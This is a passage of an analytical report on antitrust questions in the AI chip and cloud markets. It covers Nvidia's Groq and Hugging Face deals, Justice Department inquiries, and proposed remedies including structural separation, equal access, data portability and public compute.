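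Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the Justice Department and the FTC on February 4, urging them to scrutinize such deals and block or reverse any that broke the law. They listed similar arrangements by Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta since 2024. Their most worrying example was Scale AI, which labels data for training models. After Meta bought 49 percent of the company and hired its chief executive, Google, its largest customer, and many others cut ties with it.

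In a second letter, on March 19, Warren and Blumenthal asked Huang what the terms of the Groq deal were and whether Nvidia had designed it to avoid antitrust review. Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's graphics chips. OpenAI had reportedly considered using them, but the talks ended after Nvidia's deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. On March 16, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced an inference processor that used Groq's technology.

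These events suggest that OpenAI lost a possible alternative to Nvidia, but not that Nvidia bought the technology to bury it, since Nvidia released a product so quickly. The efficiency figure also came from Groq itself, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to choose Nvidia. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company "did not acquire Groq," which remained independent, according to the Miami Herald. ProMarket calls the arrangement a "quasi-merger" because the startup survives but is split in two. Other companies can still license Groq's existing designs, but many of the people most able to improve them now work for Nvidia.

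The legal question is about notice as well as competition. Companies planning a large merger in the US must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait before completing it, but a non-exclusive license generally requires no notice. Under a federal rule quoted in both letters, the agencies must disregard any device used to avoid the duty and judge the deal by its substance. To use the rule against Nvidia, the government would have to show that the purpose of the license was to avoid giving notice. Nvidia would presumably reply that it wanted the technology and the engineers but had no use for the rest of Groq's business.

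Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported on September 9, 2026, that the Justice Department had opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could fine the company but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. The maximum penalty for failing to give notice is roughly $53,000 a day, or about $14 million over the 259 days between the announcement and the Reuters report. That is less than 0.1 percent of either reported price, so a fine alone would hardly discourage another such deal. A case under Section 7 of the Clayton Act could do more, because that law covers asset purchases whether or not the companies had to give notice.

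### Hugging Face and the present state of the inquiry

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt competitors, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027.

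The department's question resembles the one Hepner raised about Wiz, but it is more serious here because Nvidia dominates chips, whereas Google was third in cloud computing when it bought Wiz. Nvidia could, for example, display versions of models that run on its own chips more prominently on Hugging Face than versions for AMD's. But developers can easily post their files elsewhere. They would lose Hugging Face's large audience, so the platform's power depends on how readily that audience would follow them.

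The wider inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the same Reuters report, adds that officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking gear and Groq processors. This allegation, which combines favored supply with bundling, is the most promising for a prosecutor, because a shortage gives Nvidia an obvious way to pressure customers and the offers might appear in emails or contracts. Officials have also looked at Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers.

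Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026) reported that two government officials told the news site Semafor in November 2026 about several Justice Department investigations that could affect Nvidia. Criminal charges did not appear likely. Huang had by then resigned as chief executive, and senior Democrats in Congress opened their own investigation into the Trump administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. By mid-November the antitrust inquiry had lasted more than two years without producing a lawsuit. Such inquiries often take years, so the delay is little indication of how strong the evidence is.

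### Do chips decide who can build frontier AI?

Nvidia's profits are good evidence that buyers lack equally good alternatives. In the three months to April 26, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion and gross profit of $61.2 billion, so its customers paid about four times what its products cost to make. After research and all other operating expenses, it kept 66 cents of every dollar of revenue. In 2024 its gross margin was between 70 and 80 percent and it had roughly 80 percent of the market, counting the cloud companies' own chips, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Its share now seems to be nearer 70 percent, but its gross margin is still 75 percent, so competitors have taken some of its sales without forcing it to cut its prices much. The shortage may partly explain this, since even a company with strong competitors can charge a lot when nobody can make enough chips.

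The cost of entry is also very high. Microsoft and Meta together spent $9 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2023, according to Warren, and by spring 2026 Nvidia was taking in that much every ten days. A new developer has to bid against buyers this large. Even if Nvidia sold its chips at production cost, a $9 billion order would still come to more than $2 billion, which few startups could pay.

A developer can reach the frontier without relying on Nvidia by using the hyperscalers' own chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. This seriously weakens the claim that Nvidia alone decides who can compete, but it weakens the wider chokepoint argument less. ThePrint reported that the cloud companies typically rented out their chips rather than selling them, so a developer avoiding Nvidia would often become more dependent on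 a hyperscaler.

AMD is an alternative without this drawback. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years. In return AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if the two sides met a series of targets. AMD can evidently win a leading developer as a customer, but it had to offer a large block of shares as well as good chips. The deal also suggests that OpenAI, at least, has considerable bargaining power over its suppliers, though a startup placing a small order could not expect the same terms.

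Chinese developers are the closest thing to an experiment on how restricting chip supply affects AI development. The US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, a much harsher restriction than anything Nvidia's critics accuse it of. Yet Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American model with downloadable weights, from Amazon, was about six months behind, even though Amazon can buy any chip and also designs its own.

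The result does not mean that Chinese developers can do without Nvidia. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, used H800s for its K2 model in 2025. It is less clear which chips Moonshot used for K3.1 Pro. If they were Nvidia's, the model is evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier with fewer or weaker chips, but not that it can do so without Nvidia. If they were Chinese, Nvidia's position is less secure than its margins suggest, although American developers might find it hard to buy the same chips.

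A developer that is three months behind the frontier also needs less computing, because it can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models. The restrictions may therefore affect who reaches the frontier first more than who gets close to it. Many businesses don't need more than a model that is close to the frontier. A startup can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and adapt it instead of training a frontier model, although it still has to buy or rent chips to run it.

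## Proposed remedies from 2023 to 2026: structural separation, equal access and public compute

Hepner's clearest call to break up a technology company concerned search, not cloud computing or chips. In November 2024, three months after a federal judge ruled that Google was a monopolist in search, the American Economic Liberties Project published a list of possible remedies. In the group's *New Economic Liberties Paper Outlines Effective Remedies* (2024), Hepner asked for "structural relief, like breaking up Android and Chrome," and for "behavioral safeguards" to keep the monopoly from returning. He also warned against letting Google "choke off innovation under the pretense of an evolving market." He is not known to have proposed separating Google Cloud or Google's chip business from the rest of the company.

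The American Economic Liberties Project (AELP) argued in *Google Broke Internet Search. It's Time to Break Up Google* (2024) that a court should remove the incentive to misbehave, because companies tend to read orders about their conduct narrowly. It also proposed giving competitors fair access to Google's web index and AI language model, and this part of the plan is the closest to the chokepoint argument. The next spring, AELP's policy director, Morgan Harper, went further and told a Senate subcommittee that Big Tech firms had become "too big to govern" and should be broken up (*Written Testimony of Morgan Harper*, 2025).

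On September 2, 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android. He wrote that Google had not used them "to effect any illegal restraints," according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge's Google antitrust ruling singes but doesn't burn search giant*. He also saw the rapid changes brought by generative AI as a reason to let the market work. Nidhi Hegde, executive director of the American Economic Liberties Project, called the ruling "a complete failure of his duty" in the group's *DOJ & States Must Appeal Judge Mehta's Act of Judicial Cowardice* (2025). In ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025), however, antitrust scholars thought he was right not to order a breakup.

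A judge has refused to make Google sell the browser that leads people to its search engine, so a judge is unlikely to make it sell Google Cloud in a case about search. Separating cloud computing from AI would need a new lawsuit or an act of Congress. The Open Markets Institute and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, have produced the most detailed plans, which rely on Congress.

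### Structural separation and the railroads

The usual precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which separated railroads from coal mines. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), the fullest of the Vanderbilt plans, cites it and later laws that kept railroads out of steamboats and trucking.

Suppose a railroad owns a coal mine and is the only way to get coal to a city, where coal sells for $5 a ton. Coal costs $3 a ton to mine and $1 to haul, and the railroad charges other mines $1.50 a ton for hauling. It makes 50 cents on a ton of another mine's coal and $1 on a ton of its own, so it gains 50 cents each time it turns away a competitor's ton and carries its own instead.

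An unregulated railroad that also owns mines could raise its charge to $2 and make a dollar on every ton, whoever mined it, so it would not need to turn rival mines away. Refusing them becomes profitable when something holds the charge down, as the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 did by requiring "reasonable and just" rates. A rule about prices can therefore give a company more reason to exclude competitors in other ways. I think the case for separation is strongest when prices are regulated, because a railroad with no mines has nothing to gain from excluding one.

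There is one documented example of this kind of favoritism in cloud computing. Ramzanali, drawing on the FTC's staff report on AI partnerships, writes that a hyperscaler gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. A ban on owning model developers would not necessarily have prevented this, because the favored company was only a partner. The ban would have to cover investments too, and even a cloud company with no stake in any developer might put its biggest customer first.

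Another precedent is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking and split J.P. Morgan in two. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI." He also points to IBM, which began selling software separately from its machines in 1969 under antitrust pressure, and so helped create the software industry. But IBM kept both businesses, so its example supports unbundling more than it supports a ban on common ownership.

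### Where to divide Google

Google is a useful test of structural separation because it designs chips, runs a cloud and builds models. Each proposed split between these businesses would leave a different conflict of interest in place.

| Dividing line | What one company could no longer own together | Conflict that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Android and Chrome from Google (Hepner and AELP) | Google's search engine and the software that leads people to it | Google would still rent computing to Gemini's competitors |
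| Cloud from models and applications (Ramzanali, 2025) | Google Cloud and Gemini | A cloud company that kept the TPUs could favor customers who use them over those who want other chips |
| Hardware from software (Ramzanali, 2026) | Gemini and any data center, cloud or chip business | Google could still favor Gemini over other models in search |
| Chips, cloud, models and applications from one another | Any two of the four | A supplier could still favor its largest customer |

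The 2025 plan does not cover computers that a company uses only for itself, so Google could sell its cloud business and keep enough data centers to train Gemini. It would no longer compete with its own cloud customers, but would still have computing power that no startup could match.

The 2026 plan removes that exception. Amazon would split into AWS and a retailer, Microsoft would spin out Azure, and Nvidia would sell its stakes in AI companies. By the same rule, Anthropic and SpaceX would have to choose between their models and their cloud businesses, although they are among the few newcomers to reach the top ten cloud providers. Ramzanali also considers the four-way split but thinks models and applications may be too closely connected to separate for now.

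The main drawback of separation is the loss of joint design. Google can design TPUs for Gemini and adjust Gemini to suit the TPU. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, objects to the railroad comparison on related grounds, arguing that coal is useful to many kinds of buyers, but a data center is useless without chips, and an AI chip is useless without a model to run. Prince, Sokol and Zhu (2025) warn more generally that forced divestiture is rare and can harm consumers. They wrote about the search case for an industry group, and all three disclose recent paid work for Google.

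Separate companies can still collaborate on design, as Nvidia and TSMC do, and Ramzanali would let model developers keep buying computing under ordinary contracts. Lockwood himself compares Intel, which both designs and makes chips, unfavorably with Nvidia, which only designs them. If integration is often a handicap, giving it up should do little harm. Google's TPUs may be an exception, but the gap in the 2025 plan would help there, since Google could keep designing chips for its own data centers after selling its cloud.

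Congress has shown little interest in any of these splits. It did not pass the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which Ramzanali thinks would probably have applied to all three big clouds. The White House is unconvinced too. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council said that concentration in AI did not seem to be a problem and that the country had at least five frontier labs. The number of labs is good evidence of competition among models, but not among the chip and cloud companies that supply them.

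### Equal access

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company own several stages of the supply chain but requires it to serve all customers, including competitors, on equal terms. Railroads are again the precedent. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) recall that railroads secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 percent while charging farmers and small businesses the full rate. They compare this with the private discounts and free credits that cloud companies give to favored customers, and they would have state utility commissions enforce the rule.

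Ramzanali's version would forbid cloud companies to discriminate among "similarly situated customers" in access, price or quality. It would also ban cloud credits, discounts for committed spending, fees for moving data out and using private data to copy customers' products. Hepner's call for behavioral safeguards alongside a breakup fits this approach, though he was talking about search.

In other proposals, equal access is a first step. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, as summarized by Teachout (2025) in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, would first require cloud companies to offer fair access under public oversight and rate regulation, and later require the big three to divest. The institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers* also suggests functional separation for Europe, in which the owner keeps the cloud business but runs it at arm's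 length from the rest of the company.

A regulator would have to look beyond published prices. Suppose Google Cloud charges everyone $3 an hour for a chip that costs $1 an hour to run. An outside developer pays Google $3, but Gemini's $3 stays inside Google. If the chip would otherwise sit idle, using it for Gemini costs Google only $1, and Google can set its AI prices on that basis. But if every chip is busy, using one for Gemini costs Google the $3 that an outsider would have paid. The regulator would therefore need separate accounts for the cloud and model businesses, and records of how much capacity was idle.

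Equal access is even harder to apply to scarce chips. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sitaraman and Narechania suggested requiring chip designers and manufacturers to serve customers equally during shortages. If Nvidia had 100,000 chips and orders for 200,000, it could fill half of each order, but customers would soon learn to order twice what they need. Giving priority to customers with finished data centers would avoid that problem but favor the largest companies.

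Sitaraman and Narechania point out that separation is easier to police because a company either owns a forbidden business or it does not. Deciding which businesses to forbid in the first place is harder, since each big cloud company sells hundreds of products. Ramzanali would have an agency decide which of them the company must give up.

Equal access could also slow investment. A company building a data center wants customers who will commit for years, and it offers discounts to get them. Ramzanali's ban would apply to cloud companies of every size, so CoreWeave could no longer use such discounts to win customers from Amazon. A better rule might let a company offer any discount if it publishes the terms and offers them to everyone who makes the same commitment. Large customers would still get the best prices.

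In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali treats slower investment partly as a benefit. The five largest builders expected to spend about $700 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, and he argues that common ownership encourages them to overbuild. He may be right about the financial risk, but overbuilding also helps startups looking for chips during a shortage, so preventing a crash and making computing cheaper are to some extent competing goals.

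### Moving between clouds

Data portability lets a customer take its data to another provider, much as US phone companies must let customers keep their numbers when they switch. Interoperability lets systems on different clouds work together continuously. Ramzanali gives the example of a life science company that stores its data on AWS, analyzes it on Azure, trains a model on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and runs the finished model on Google Cloud.

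Portability is the simpler of the two to enforce. Under Ramzanali's plan, a regulator would check that transfers were free and reasonably quick. But free transfers would remove only part of the cost of leaving. At an illustrative five cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $50,000. If ten engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, then spent six months rewriting software for the new cloud, that would add $1 million, so abolishing the transfer fee would save the customer less than 5 percent of the total.

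Interoperability addresses the larger cost but requires much more supervision. An agency would have to decide which products must work together, choose technical standards and check that the connections kept working as the products changed. Truth on the Market (2024) objects that such rules impose expensive design requirements and let competitors benefit from work they did not pay for, which weakens the incentive to improve a service. Ramzanali's plan partly meets this objection. The agency would select products by popularity and technical feasibility, so new features would usually be exempt at first, and open standards already exist for many older ones.

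The same approach could apply to chips. *After the AI Crash* proposes interoperability for software such as CUDA, which would make it easier to move programs from Nvidia's chips to AMD's. A regulator would find it easier to stop Nvidia from blocking such moves than to make CUDA programs run equally well on a competitor's chips, because performance depends on how each chip works.

Since the largest AI developers already use several clouds, these measures would mostly help startups and ordinary businesses.

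### Public compute

Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns or funds and opens to researchers, agencies or companies. Sitaraman and Narechania describe it as a public option alongside private clouds, as public libraries exist alongside bookstores. It would give developers another supplier without forcing any company to sell anything.

The US already has a small version of public compute. The National Science Foundation's pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to commercial and government computing. Much of the government's share comes from the Energy Department's national laboratories. As of March 2026, a bill to extend the program beyond its pilot was pending in Congress. Because the NAIRR serves researchers, it does little for a startup that wants to train a commercial model. Ramzanali also notes critics' warning that paying for credits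 on commercial clouds would strengthen the hyperscalers.

In March 2026 he proposed that public bodies buy data centers cheaply after an AI crash. Newer cloud companies and the financing vehicles behind some data centers might go bankrupt, and their buildings and chips might be auctioned. Congress could authorize the national laboratories and state computing programs to buy them, taking care not to bid up the price. The plan depends on a crash that had not happened by the third quarter of 2026, when the cloud market was still growing fast. The data centers might also be cheap because their chips are old or their electricity is expensive.

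Even a successful purchase would be small by the industry's standards. Ramzanali mentions an $8 billion data center that two companies were building for Anthropic to use. That amount is just over 1 percent of the $700 billion that the five largest builders expected to spend in 2026.

A public data center of 100 megawatts could support many university projects and some capable smaller models, but it would not put its users on equal terms with a frontier lab. The 2,048 chips used to train DeepSeek's V3 model would need about 3 megawatts if each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.5 kilowatts, so the data center could hold more than 30 clusters of that size. OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia covers 10 gigawatts, a hundred times the data center's capacity, though OpenAI needs a good deal of its capacity to answer queries rather than to train models.

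Lockwood doubts that the government could run such a system well. He thinks it cannot hire leading AI engineers at public salaries, and that duplicating the industry's infrastructure would be extremely expensive. His case is strong against the government building its own frontier models but weaker against public computing, because the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have provided supercomputers for decades, as he himself stresses. They rely heavily on contractors, and a public cloud could do the same.

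That help would keep the government dependent on the companies it was trying to offer an alternative to. A bankrupt data center would probably be full of Nvidia's chips, and programs written for them would give Nvidia an advantage when the chips needed replacing. Buying used equipment would not initially give Nvidia new money, and a public buyer could insist on software that runs on other chips. The national laboratories already run such software on two of their largest supercomputers, Frontier and El Capitan, which use AMD's processors. But TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both AMD and Nvidia, so even a public cloud with no Nvidia hardware would rely on the same manufacturer.
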